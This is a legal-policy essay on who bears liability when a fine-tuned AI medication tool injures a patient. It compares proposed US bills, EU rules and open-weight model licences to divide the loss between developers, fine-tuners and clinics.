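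The patient could hold a developer liable on any of four grounds: careless design, careless failure to warn, breach of an express promise about the product, or a defect that made the product unreasonably dangerous. The last is strict liability, which would apply even if she had no contract with the developer.

A claimant alleging careless design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed, unless the product's design was "manifestly unreasonable". A court could infer a defect from the accident itself if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from defects and this one was not caused solely by something else. A product that broke a relevant safety law would be defective, but obeying the law would only be evidence in the developer's favour.

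The clause on alternative designs refers to negligence but not to strict liability. Read literally, it would let the patient sue under strict liability without proving a safer design, even though many state courts now require that proof in such suits. The sponsors may not have intended this.

A deployer is liable "as a developer" if it substantially modified the product, or if it intentionally misused the product and the misuse caused the harm. The patient would still have to prove one of the four grounds against it. A deployer is not liable merely for licensing and using the product.

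A merely careless clinic falls into neither category. If a nurse misreads the screen, the misuse is accidental, so the patient would have to rely on state malpractice law, which the bill leaves in place unless the two conflict. She might need a separate lawsuit, because section 302 requires the federal court to dismiss a deployer on request if:

- the developer is a party to the case and within the court's jurisdiction,
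- the developer can pay any likely judgment, and
- the deployer did not substantially modify or intentionally misuse the product.

If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer may owe everything the developer would have owed. A clinic that did nothing wrong could owe the patient 1,000,000. It could then seek indemnity from the developer, including its legal costs, but that right is worth little if the developer is bankrupt and more if it is a foreign company with money. The bill would also require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, though the agent need not have any assets.

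The stand-in rule is harsh on the clinic, but it gives clinics a reason to check, before buying, whether a supplier is insured and whether an American court could reach it. Without the rule, only the patient would bear the loss if the supplier disappeared, so a clinic would have little reason to check.

### Is the fine-tuner a developer?

The bill has only two categories, developers and deployers. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and "design" includes fine-tuning. The fine-tuner designed and produced the medication tool, so it seems to be the tool's developer, while the firm that trained the base model is the developer of a different product.

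The fine-tuner could answer that it is a deployer, since it operates the base model for use by others. It would then be liable only for a substantial modification, which the bill defines as a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. Turning a general model into a dosing tool clearly changes its purpose. But a developer that licenses a model for fine-tuning has authorised changes to it, and if its customers include hospitals, it can probably anticipate medical ones.

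On this reading, the fine-tuner did not substantially modify anything, so the court would have to dismiss the claim against it if the developer is present and solvent. If the fault came entirely from the fine-tuner's data, the developer may also have a good defence, because its own product was sound. The patient would then have no claim under the bill against the fine-tuner, even though it caused her injury.

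A court would probably avoid that result by treating the fine-tuner as a developer. The bill would be clearer if it provided that a firm that trains a model further and sells the resulting product is the developer of that product, whether or not anyone anticipated the change.

If the developer's licence forbids medical use, medical fine-tuning is unauthorised and the fine-tuner looks more like a modifier, though it could still argue that the developer anticipated the change. If the licence does not specify a use, the court infers the intended use from the market the developer targeted and how it distributed the product. For a model sold to businesses of every kind, that inference favours the fine-tuner. Under the EU directive, a licence that does not specify a use may instead favour the developer.

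Even on the better reading, section 302 is unclear because it refers to "the developer" as if there were only one. Suppose the fine-tuner is bankrupt, but the base model's developer is solvent and already in court. The clinic is liable in the fine-tuner's place if "the developer" means the firm that made the tool, but it can have the case against it dismissed if the term means the firm that trained the base model.

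### "Jointly and severally liable" for a portion

Section 302(c) applies when a developer and a deployer both contributed to a harm. Each may be "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". The phrase seems to contradict itself, because a firm that owes only its own portion is only severally liable.

Suppose a court treats the fine-tuner as a deployer that substantially modified the model, and attributes 60 percent of the harm to it and 40 percent to the developer. If the court applies the word "portion", the patient can collect only 400,000 from the developer and must get the other 600,000 from the fine-tuner, a firm with 20 staff. If it applies "jointly and severally", she can collect the full 1,000,000 from the developer.

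The bill's other clauses leave unclear whether a developer or deployer can owe more than its own share of the damages. A deployer partly at fault may recover only the developer's share through indemnity, which suggests that the deployer might have had to pay more than its own. But the bill gives the developer no matching right against a deployer, and it probably would if the developer could owe the whole sum.

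Tort law offers a way to reconcile the two phrases. When an injury cannot be divided, courts have traditionally treated each wrongdoer as a cause of all of it. One wrong dose produced one injury, so the "portion" each firm caused would be the whole injury. Liability for portions would then apply only to harms that a court can separate, such as two overdoses on different days. This reading gives both phrases some effect, but defendants would certainly contest it. Congress could settle the question by deleting either phrase.

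### What contracts could still do under the AI LEAD Act

Title II, "Unconscionable liability limitations", has the same heading as the subtitle in Senator Blackburn's draft. Title II would bar a developer from using its contract with a deployer to waive rights, rule out a forum or procedure, or "unreasonably" limit liability for harm from the product. The same ban would apply to a developer's or deployer's terms and conditions, and courts could not enforce a term that breaks it.

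A cap of 60,000 on a loss of 1,000,000 might well be unreasonable, though the bill gives no test for reasonableness. A compulsory arbitration clause would probably be invalid because it keeps disputes out of court. Striking out either term would help the fine-tuner recover from the developer.

The bill does not mention indemnities in the developer's favour, which is a larger omission. A developer could argue that an indemnity like OpenAI's does not limit liability, because it only passes the cost on after the patient has been paid. The fine-tuner could reply that the indemnity waives the deployer's right under the bill to seek indemnity from the developer. That reply works only if the fine-tuner is a deployer, a status that makes its position unclear elsewhere.

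If every firm in the clinic case is solvent and in court, the clinic will likely be dismissed from the federal case, and the patient will likely prove that the tool was defective and recover from the fine-tuner as the tool's developer. She will likely also recover from the base model's developer if she proves that the base model was defective and contributed to her injury. Section 302(c) of the bill covers only the division of a loss between a developer and a deployer, so a court would have to borrow a rule from existing law to divide the loss between two developers.

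Only individuals, classes of individuals and government lawyers may sue under the bill, although its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". So the clinic could not use it to recover its own losses, such as the 40,000 it spent rechecking prescriptions.

### A manufacturer unless it proves otherwise

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, published a model bill for state legislatures, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, in July 2026. The bill would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A company is a frontier developer if it carried out a training run above a suggested 10²⁶ operations, or if it develops, maintains or controls a frontier model.

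The developer can avoid liability only by proving that a third party substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. The alteration must have materially changed the model's capabilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer could not reasonably have foreseen. Routine fine-tuning does not count, nor does any change that the developer knew or should have known would be enabled by releasing the model.

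This exception is very narrow. If an expert shows that only the fine-tuned model gives the wrong dose, the American rule on component suppliers would usually protect a developer that had just supplied the model. But under the model bill, the developer remains the manufacturer because it licensed the model for fine-tuning and could foresee the change.

The developer could still win on other grounds. The patient must show that the model was defective, and each defendant is liable only to the extent that its own acts or omissions were a proximate cause of the harm. But the factors for judging a defect include whether the developer managed the risks of downstream fine-tuning and tested the model for high-risk fields where it could foresee the model being used. A developer that sold to medical companies without testing the model for medical use would have a weak defence.

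Liability is joint and several across the whole chain, including developers, distributors and deployers. "Fine-tuning for resale" or hosting makes a firm a distributor. A fine-tuner could also count as a frontier developer if its version is a frontier model that it develops or controls, in which case both it and the original developer are manufacturers. It is therefore unclear which label applies to a fine-tuner, but it can be liable to the patient under either.

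If fault is divided as in the earlier example, with 50 percent to the fine-tuner, 30 percent to the clinic and 20 percent to the developer, the patient could collect the full 1,000,000 from any of them, including the clinic, which the AI LEAD Act would have released. If the developer pays the full amount, it can recover 500,000 from the fine-tuner and 300,000 from the clinic. When dividing the loss, the court considers how much each firm contributed to the harm and the defect, what information it had, and how close its actions were to the injury.

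The developer could not shift its remaining 200,000 to the fine-tuner, because the bill voids any promise to indemnify a frontier developer. If the fine-tuner paid the patient instead, the developer probably could not use a cap based on annual fees to avoid its 200,000 share, because the bill also voids terms that limit claims brought under the bill. Neither ban stops the developer from indemnifying its customers.

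This would affect safety spending. In the earlier example, the developer's tests cost 4,000 a year and avoid 10,000 of expected loss per clinic. A developer that bears 20 percent of each loss saves 2,000 per clinic by testing, so the tests save it more than they cost once three clinics use the tool. A developer that can pass its whole share to the fine-tuner saves nothing, regardless of the number of clinics, at least while the fine-tuner can pay. But the ban would also prevent a large hospital chain from accepting the risk in return for a discount, even if it had the staff to manage it.

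To deal with developers that avoid creating awkward documents, the bill also requires frontier developers to keep evaluation results, logs, incident reports and similar records for six years. If a developer cannot produce them, the court may draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing records would have hurt the developer's case. The EU directive's presumption is stronger because the court must apply it, but it covers only evidence that the defendant has and fails to disclose. Under the model bill, the fine-tuner and the clinic have to keep records only if they are frontier developers themselves.

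The bill's exclusion for a model "designed and deployed exclusively" for one well-defined task in a constrained environment could fail in practice. The developer could argue that the medication model fits this description and that the bill therefore does not cover the case. The patient would answer that the underlying model was designed for many tasks and that fine-tuning did not remove its other abilities.

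The ban on terms that fix the forum in advance may not work against arbitration clauses, because the Federal Arbitration Act generally overrides state laws that bar their enforcement, and only Congress could create an exception to the Act.

### Presumptions for careful firms in Illinois and Maryland

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (SB 3590), which Senator Mary Edly-Allen introduced on 5 February 2026, also places liability first on the developer. So does Maryland's *Civil Actions* (HB 712), which Delegate Grammer introduced on 2 February 2026 and which went to the House Judiciary Committee. Under both bills as introduced, the patient would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, since neither imposes strict liability.

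Both bills help defendants that follow good practice. Under the Maryland bill, a court would presume that a product is not defective if its developer tested it in line with industry best practices, reduced foreseeable risks as far as possible and disclosed them. A deployer would get the same presumption if it adopted and followed a suitable risk management policy. The patient could rebut either presumption.

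The presumption for deployers is strange, because a clinic's policy has no bearing on whether the software it bought is defective. The presumption matters mainly to a deployer that changed the product, since an ordinary user is not liable under the bill. A fine-tuner that counted as a deployer could start a trial with an advantage for following its own policy, even if its tool often gave wrong doses. The Future of Life Institute takes the opposite approach, in which complying with a regulation or industry standard does not by itself defeat liability.

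If a deployer makes a "material and substantial change", Maryland's bill would let the patient hold the deployer liable in place of the developer, and Illinois's would treat the deployer as a developer. Both bills exempt deployers with fewer than 20 employees or fewer than 10,000 users, so a big clinic could be exempt if few people use its product. The fine-tuner has exactly 20 employees but probably far fewer than 10,000 users, so it would probably be exempt as a deployer. It could still be liable as a developer, because the definition of a developer has no exemption for small firms.

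Both bills have drafting errors. The Illinois bill joins its three grounds of liability with "and", so read literally, it would require a patient to prove all three of careless design, careless warnings and a broken promise. Both bills would also require her to prove that the developer "accounted for" foreseeable uses, when her complaint would normally be that it did not. The Illinois bill also grants the same presumption twice, each time "if and only if" a firm meets a different set of conditions.

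The Illinois and Maryland bills repeat the AI LEAD Act's phrase about joint and several liability for a portion of the harm. The Illinois bill would then reduce the damages a deployer owes by the share attributable to anyone else's violation of the developer's duties, which makes the deployer's liability several in effect. Maryland's bill would clearly help patients who were partly at fault, because it would only reduce their damages, while the state still generally bars negligence claims by people who were even slightly at fault.

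| | AI LEAD Act | Future of Life Institute's model bill | Illinois SB 3590 | Maryland HB 712 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bearer | Developer | Frontier developer, jointly with others that caused the harm | Developer | Developer |
| What shifts or extends liability | Substantial modification or intentional misuse by the deployer; a developer that is insolvent or out of reach | An unforeseeable alteration that caused the harm | Material and substantial change, or intentional misuse, by the deployer | The same, with the deployer liable in the developer's place |
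| Burden of proof | Patient, though the court may infer a defect | Patient on defect and cause; developer on alteration; missing records may count against the developer | Patient, who may face a presumption of no defect | Patient, who may face a presumption of no defect |
| Can a contract change it? | Not by waiver or unreasonable limit; indemnities unclear | Not by waiver, limit or indemnity in the developer's favour | No special rule | No special rule |
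| Fine-tuner's position | Probably a developer, possibly a deployer | Distributor or frontier developer, jointly liable either way | Probably a developer | Probably a developer |

### Immunity for tools that professionals use

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, S. 2081, would give AI developers immunity when licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. To qualify, a developer would have to publish key design specifications and a model card, a document that typically describes a model's abilities and limits. The bill would also override state rules on liability for such uses.

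If a doctor at the clinic relied on the tool, the AI LEAD Act would release the clinic from the lawsuit but keep the developer in it. The RISE Act would release a developer that had published the required documents, leaving the patient to sue the doctor or the clinic. Its rationale is that a professional who knows a model's limits can decide when to trust it.

The RISE Act resembles a penalty default, but the patient may never see the model card and cannot respond to it by refusing the deal or asking for a better price. The card is also less useful to a doctor who uses a fine-tuned version, because it describes the base model. Unless the fine-tuner publishes its own test results, the doctor has little basis for judging the tool.

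### Bills about AI agents

Representative Lori Trahan's proposed Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act covers harm by agents. Her press release of 7 October 2026, carried by Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, which invites comments before formal introduction. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

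The draft's strict liability for developers would help the injured patient only if the tool counts as an agent. A tool that sends prescriptions to a pharmacy by itself is much closer to being an agent than one that only displays advice to a nurse.

Hawley's bill with Senator Chris Murphy, the AI Agent Accountability Act, concerns hacking and would not help this patient, but it shows how a statute can set different standards for two firms. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, reports that the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to install reasonable safeguards. The standard for the operator is closer to knowing recklessness about the damage.

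The developer therefore faces a stricter standard than the firm that gives the agent its task. That makes sense if developers can better limit what a model can do, but it gives a careless operator little reason to fear liability. Both could face criminal as well as civil liability, and Murphy has said executives might go to prison. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported the bill's introduction on 1 October.

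Senator Blackburn's March draft, the Trump America AI Act, is broader. It would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would override some state AI rules but let states enact stronger protections, so a company could still face different duties in different states.

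### Objections and the sponsors' replies

The most common political objection concerns competition with China. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee raised it in some form at a hearing on 30 September. Rick Scott said the United States had to stay competitive in AI, and Joni Ernst said she did not want it to fall behind. The White House had just obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI executives, which President Trump called "morally binding".

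Durbin replies in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims to Sue AI Companies* that companies should keep innovating, but responsibly. The sponsors argue in their one-page summary, also from the Committee, that without liability, society bears the consequences of the companies' choices. These replies give reasons why liability is fair but no estimate of how much it would slow American developers.

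The sponsors of the AI LEAD Act could have given a better answer, which is that the Act also applies to foreign developers. If a clinic buys from a developer beyond the reach of American courts, the clinic may have to pay in the developer's place. This would make such a Chinese supplier less attractive to American businesses, but it would not help American companies compete for customers abroad.

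Hawley compares AI to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the maker. The comparison works well for a chatbot that one company builds and sells to families. It works less well in the clinic case, where the developer is like a parts supplier and the fine-tuner is like the toymaker. A parent can sometimes sue both, but courts still need a rule for dividing the loss between them.

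On the Drug and Device Law Blog (2025), lawyers who defend drug and device makers object to the AI LEAD Act's formal findings, which blame an AI chatbot for teenagers' deaths. They point out that no court had yet found a company liable in the chatbot cases, and they see the bill as a sign of how current sentiment could shape the law. They are right that an allegation does not establish fault. But *Garcia* ended in a settlement, and if other companies also settle, a legislature that waits for verdicts could wait many years.

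The same lawyers note that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects, which are faults in one copy of a product but not in others. The omission may matter little, because the bill's definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviour. A developer could not easily argue that an unplanned dangerous ability was outside the design.

Leake & Andersson raise a more practical problem with "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not define. A claimant who meets that standard does not have to prove that a safer design existed, so the two sides would fight over the standard in many cases. The sponsors promise more predictable outcomes for industry in their findings, and a definition or a few examples would help to achieve that.

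The bill's retroactivity is harder to defend. It would apply to any lawsuit that begins after enactment, even if the injury happened earlier. This could compensate people whom current law has failed, but it would not prevent their injuries, because developers cannot go back and test models they have already released. Companies would also challenge it as a violation of due process. The Future of Life Institute's bill avoids most of this difficulty by covering only harm that occurs after it takes effect, although the model may be older.

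Some experts want Congress to go further than Hawley and Murphy have proposed. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to deal with many AI harms, but he also recommended strict liability for developers. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company wanted to work with Hawley on legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not endorse any of these liability rules.

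## Open-weight models and modifiers the developer never deals with

The American bills fit a developer that can identify its customers, charge them and refuse to serve them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the trained weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. It usually has no individual contract with the firms that do so, receives no payment from them, and cannot see what they do with the model on their own computers.

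In November 2026 the chairs of two US House committees reported that American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models is already widespread but often hard to track (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or had paid one. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reports that the maker of the coding tool Cursor built its Composer 2 product on Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

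The chairmen worry mainly about security and dependence, but the same facts matter for liability. Firms that never negotiate with each other cannot agree to change a bad default rule, so who bears the loss depends on the default and any standard licence that came with the download.

The developer also cannot recall the weights. If OpenAI finds a dangerous flaw in a model it hosts, it can replace that model for every customer. An open-weight developer can publish a corrected version, but the old copies keep working. Several people may also modify a model in turn. Williams and colleagues noted in 2025 that the model-sharing site Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many of which seemed to be modified versions of others. The fine-tuner in the clinic case might therefore start from a version that a stranger has already changed.

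### Four open licences

Open-weight models come with different licences. Many AI developers use Apache 2.0, a general software licence. Meta wrote its own licence for Llama 4 in 2025. Alibaba wrote one in 2024 for some of its Qwen models, but it releases many others under Apache 2.0. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its BLOOM language model in 2022 under a licence that restricts how people may use it.

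| | Apache 2.0 | Llama 4 | BLOOM | Qwen licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty | None; "as is" | None; "as is" | None; "as is" | None; "as is" |
| Developer's liability to the licensee | None, unless the law or a written agreement requires it | None for lost profits or indirect losses | None, unless the law or a written agreement requires it | None |
| Licensee's indemnity | Only for claims that arise because the licensee gave others a warranty or similar promise | Third-party claims related to its use or distribution | As in Apache 2.0 | Third-party claims related to its use or distribution |
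| Limits on use | None | No unlicensed medical practice, among other bans; very large firms need a separate licence | No medical advice, among other bans | Products with over 100 million monthly users need a separate licence |
| Later recipients | Must get a copy of the licence; a modifier may add its own terms | Must get a copy of the licence | Must accept the same limits on use | Must get a copy of the licence |

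The MIT licence, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek chose for its R1 model, is shorter still. It disclaims all warranties and liability and contains no indemnity clause.

A fine-tuner with 20 staff that downloads a Llama or Qwen model may have promised to cover the model's developer, a very large company, for a patient's 1,000,000 claim. Apache 2.0 requires much less. If the fine-tuner guarantees to the clinic that its tool is accurate, and somebody sues the developer because of that guarantee, the fine-tuner must cover the developer. A patient's claim would normally rest on her injury rather than on the guarantee, so this clause would seldom apply.

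In the United States, the fine-tuner would probably have no implied warranty even if the licence were silent. The Uniform Commercial Code attaches the warranty of merchantability to sales, and a sale requires a price.

The fine-tuner would breach the BLOOM licence from the start, because the licence bans medical advice. It is less certain whether such a ban binds the next modifier. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that an open-source licensor could enforce its licence conditions through copyright, which applies to anyone who copies the software. But it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. If it does not, the licence is only a contract and binds only people who accept it. A modifier could then free later recipients from its terms by removing the licence before passing the model on.

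The clinic is even further removed from the developer. If its staff log in to a hosted tool, they don't copy the model's weights, need a licence for them or accept the licence's terms.

### Why the disclaimer does not bind the patient

All these disclaimers limit what a licensee can claim from the developer. The patient is not a licensee, so she gave up no claims when the fine-tuner downloaded the model. The same principle applies to products in general under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement, where a seller's disclaimer does not defeat an otherwise valid product liability claim for personal injury.

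In the EU, no contract can remove an injured person's rights under the Product Liability Directive. According to the directive's preamble, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a firm cannot avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. A developer that publishes a long list of known failures with its weights therefore helps careful fine-tuners but does not necessarily protect itself.

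A free release can defeat her claim for a different reason, because the directive does not apply to all free software.

### When free weights fall outside the Product Liability Directive

The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting such software on an open repository does not by itself put it on the market. The supplier acts commercially if it charges a price, or if it asks for personal data and uses them for anything other than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. Supply by a nonprofit is usually not commercial.

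However, supplying something for free can still be commercial. The preamble gives the example of products a company hands out in a sponsoring campaign. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid cloud service is doing something similar, though no court has yet decided such a case.

| How the developer releases the base model | Likely position under the directive |
|---|---|
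| A university publishes it free under Apache 2.0 | Outside |
| A company charges for the weights | Covered |
| A company asks for users' personal data and uses them for marketing | Covered |
| A company publishes it free and sells a hosted version | Uncertain, but probably covered |
| A company publishes it free but bans some uses or some users | Probably covered if the release is commercial |

The last row depends on what counts as open-source software. The preamble describes software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may run, study, change and redistribute. The Llama, BLOOM and Qwen licences each deny some people one of these freedoms. Even a model under the Apache licence may not qualify if the developer publishes only the weights. A court would have to decide whether weights without the training code and data count as "source code". A noncommercial developer would also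 have the defence that it never placed a product on the market.

If the exclusion applies, the fine-tuner is liable for defects the developer introduced as well as its own, because a manufacturer that builds free software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software. The directive does not make the noncommercial developer liable, so it gives the fine-tuner no recourse against that developer. The patient or the fine-tuner could still try to show under national law that the developer was negligent.

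A commercial developer remains responsible for modifications it "authorises or consents to", and Apache 2.0 expressly permits anyone to modify the model. A literal reading could make the developer responsible for changes by people it has never heard of, but a court would more likely distinguish permission under copyright law from real involvement in a product.

### The AI Act's open-source exemptions

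The AI Act also exempts some open releases, but under different criteria. It generally does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences, except for high-risk systems, prohibited uses and systems with transparency duties, such as chatbots. If the fine-tuner put its medication tool on the market under Apache 2.0, the high-risk rules would still apply.

A separate exemption covers general-purpose models. If the licence lets people use, change and redistribute the model, and the developer publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use, the developer does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for firms that build on the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

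Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it allows only noncommercial use or requires a separate licence above a certain number of users. The Llama and Qwen licences in the table would therefore not qualify. A safety restriction like BLOOM's medical ban is harder to classify.

The exemption deprives a medical fine-tuner of the information it most needs, such as the base model's known limitations. The fine-tuner uses far less compute than the one-third threshold, so it does not become the model's provider, but it must investigate the base model on its own to document its finished tool.

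The rule on written agreements still covers open general-purpose models. Once it applies, a fine-tuner would therefore need an agreement with a developer that may not know the fine-tuner exists. Schnurr's proposal to require a direct contract would spare most open-weight developers but leave the fine-tuner no better informed.

### Three rules for harm after a modification

A legislature could make the modifier liable, make the developer liable for modifications it could foresee, or make both liable.

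*Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, 2026) gives the best argument for holding modifiers liable. Existing law tends to treat fine-tuning as a way of using a model, but Zhang calls it "capability reconfiguration" because it changes the limits of a model's behaviour, its risks and the settings it suits. Zhang therefore argues that liability should depend on who can control those changes. Fine-tuners would owe a duty of care throughout the fine-tuning process, be separately liable for their data, and have to disclose risks and keep records. An objective standard would determine which new capabilities they should have foreseen.

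This fits the medication tool well, since the fine-tuner chose the data and the medical purpose. Open weights strengthen the argument, because a firm that holds the weights can examine the model more thoroughly than one that uses it through a developer's interface. In the earlier example, the total cost was 25,000 when only the fine-tuner was liable, because the developer skipped its tests. If the fine-tuner can run those tests itself for 4,000 and correct what it finds, the total falls to 19,000.

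The saving shrinks when many firms use the same model. If 100 fine-tuners each spend 4,000 on the same tests, they spend 400,000 in total on tests the developer could have run once. Hacker and Holweg argue for duties on developers because one developer can fix a problem in the base model in place of a thousand downstream firms. Zhang's principle also supports some liability for the developer, which alone controlled what the base model learned.

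Holding a developer liable for every foreseeable modification is much harder to justify when the model's weights are open. A developer that invites everyone to change its model can foresee almost any kind of change, including fine-tuning for medical use and the removal of safeguards. The exception for unforeseeable alterations in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would therefore seldom protect such a developer. Under that bill, a model's capabilities also include what it can do after later fine-tuning, so fine-tuning by a stranger could help bring the original model within the bill's scope.

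The rule does have the advantage of making developers think about modifications before release, when they can still do something about them. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, so testing only the published version does not cover the versions many people will use.

Williams and colleagues want regulators to require developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments. They acknowledge that many other duties, such as checking customers' identities or monitoring what they do, are impractical for open models. They would also place duties on some modifiers, but only if the original model is already regulated. A modifier that knowingly changed the safeguards significantly, or had other reason to believe the risk might be unacceptable, would have to register and show that its version is acceptably safe.

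One possible warning sign in their proposal is that the modified model performs much better than the original in a high-risk field. That makes sense for weapons research, where greater ability is the danger, but the patient was hurt because the tool was not good enough. This test could overlook a careless medical fine-tuner whose version is no better than the original, so it would not replace a liability rule.

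The best rule for the clinic case would make the developer liable for flaws that reasonable testing before release, including tests on a few fine-tuned versions, would have revealed, and for failing to publish the flaws it knew about. The fine-tuner would be liable for the safety of its finished tool. Each firm would then have a reason to take its own precautions, as under the negligence rule in the earlier example. However, a court would have to find out where the error came from.

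### Tracing the wrong dose

Comparing the base and fine-tuned models, as Hacker and Holweg propose, could settle that question. They would hold the developer liable only if the base model produces the harmful answer at a statistically significant rate. If the modification made the problem worse, the developer and the modifier may both be liable.

Suppose an expert asks each model the nurse's question 1,000 times. The base model gives the wrong dose 20 times and the fine-tuned model 80 times. Fine-tuning accounts for 60 of the 80 errors, or three quarters, so a court might assign 750,000 of the loss to the fine-tuner and 250,000 to the developer. The court would first have to decide whether a 2 percent error rate makes a general-purpose model defective, which the comparison cannot show.

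The comparison can also mislead. If the base model refuses to recommend doses and the fine-tuner trained it to answer, the error appears only in the fine-tuned version, even though the wrong figure may come from the developer's training data. To check, an expert would need to get around the refusal, for example by asking the base model to complete a sentence from a drug reference.

The choice of test matters too. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found that ordinary fine-tuning often made a model safer on some tests and less safe on others. Each side in a lawsuit could therefore find a respectable test that favours it, and the court should prefer one that resembles how the clinic actually uses the model.

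Open weights make one part of this work easier. A developer can retire or alter a hosted model, but copies of a published one survive. The expert still has to know which copy the fine-tuner used and what happened to it afterwards, which requires records of:

- the exact file at each stage, identified by a digital fingerprint
- the data and settings each modifier used
- the results of tests before release
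- the nurse's question, any instructions or documents the tool added to it, and the answer

A saved copy of the weights is not enough if the fine-tuner retrains its tool regularly. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) recommends describing the training recipe as well, because nobody can tell from one saved version how the next will perform. The US Food and Drug Administration already encourages something similar for medical devices. It can approve a plan for future retraining along with the device, and it recommends that the manufacturer record any update that fails the plan's criteria and leave it out of the product.

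Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of original models. If a developer had not deposited its model there, a court would presume that the base model was at fault, and the developer could rebut this by letting a neutral expert examine the model in confidence. The presumption would need new legislation. Open-weight developers could comply with almost no extra work, since they have already published the file. A second register, for modified models, would fill a larger gap, but a voluntary one is unlikely to attract the careless or anonymous modifiers whose records a court would most want.

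Existing EU law gives the fine-tuner a stronger reason to keep logs. If a product cannot record its own operation when the law requires it to, the court presumes that the product was defective.

### Would liability stop developers from releasing weights?

The main objection to making developers liable is that they would stop publishing their models. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warns in *A guide to crafting a liability regime* that pending lawsuits could impose massive punishments on developers of general-purpose tools for their users' wrongdoing.

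The objection is particularly strong for open weights because the developer gives most of the benefit away. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, treats such "externalized benefits" as significant in deciding who should be liable for misuse. In the earlier example, a strictly liable developer that had tested its model still faced an expected loss of 20,000 a year per clinic. If 500 clinics used tools built on its free model, the developer would face an expected loss of 10 million a year, with no licence fees to cover it. It would probably withdraw the model, even if those clinics gained far more than 10 million from it.

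Hong Wu's *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts* proposes exempting noncommercial, fully open-source AI from liability and keeping fault as the general rule for other AI. According to IAPP's *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, China's highest court also makes fault the default for harm involving AI, to avoid discouraging a young industry. A patient who managed to sue a Chinese developer in China would therefore have to prove that the developer was careless.

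The objection is much weaker against liability for negligence. The developer would have to spend 4,000 on tests that avoid 5 million a year in expected losses across 500 clinics. Hardly any serious developer would abandon a release over that cost. A full exemption would leave it with no legal reason to run the tests, even though it cannot recall the model after release to fix a problem they would have revealed. Large companies also publish weights for commercial reasons, such as attracting customers to their other services, so they keep some of the benefit.

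There is little evidence on how large the risk is. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verified cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. If such harm really is rare, liability would protect few people but also cost developers little.

### The clinic case with downloaded weights

Suppose the fine-tuner paid nothing for its base model. A developer published the original under Apache 2.0, and a volunteer compressed it to run on cheaper computers and posted the result. The fine-tuner trained that version to give medication advice. The clinic bought the finished tool, and the patient lost 1,000,000. An expert tests all three versions to find which one first gives the wrong dose.

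| First version with the error | Fine-tuner's position in the EU | Developer's position in the EU | Volunteer's position in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | Liable | Liable if the release was commercial and the model was defective; otherwise only for negligence | Probably not liable |
| Compressed model | Liable | Probably not liable | Outside the directive; possibly liable for negligence |
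| Medication tool | Liable | Probably not liable | Probably not liable |

The fine-tuner is liable in every row because it put the finished tool on the market. If the volunteer introduced the error, the fine-tuner may not even be able to find them. It could have protected itself by starting from the developer's original file, or by testing both versions on the same medical questions before fine-tuning.

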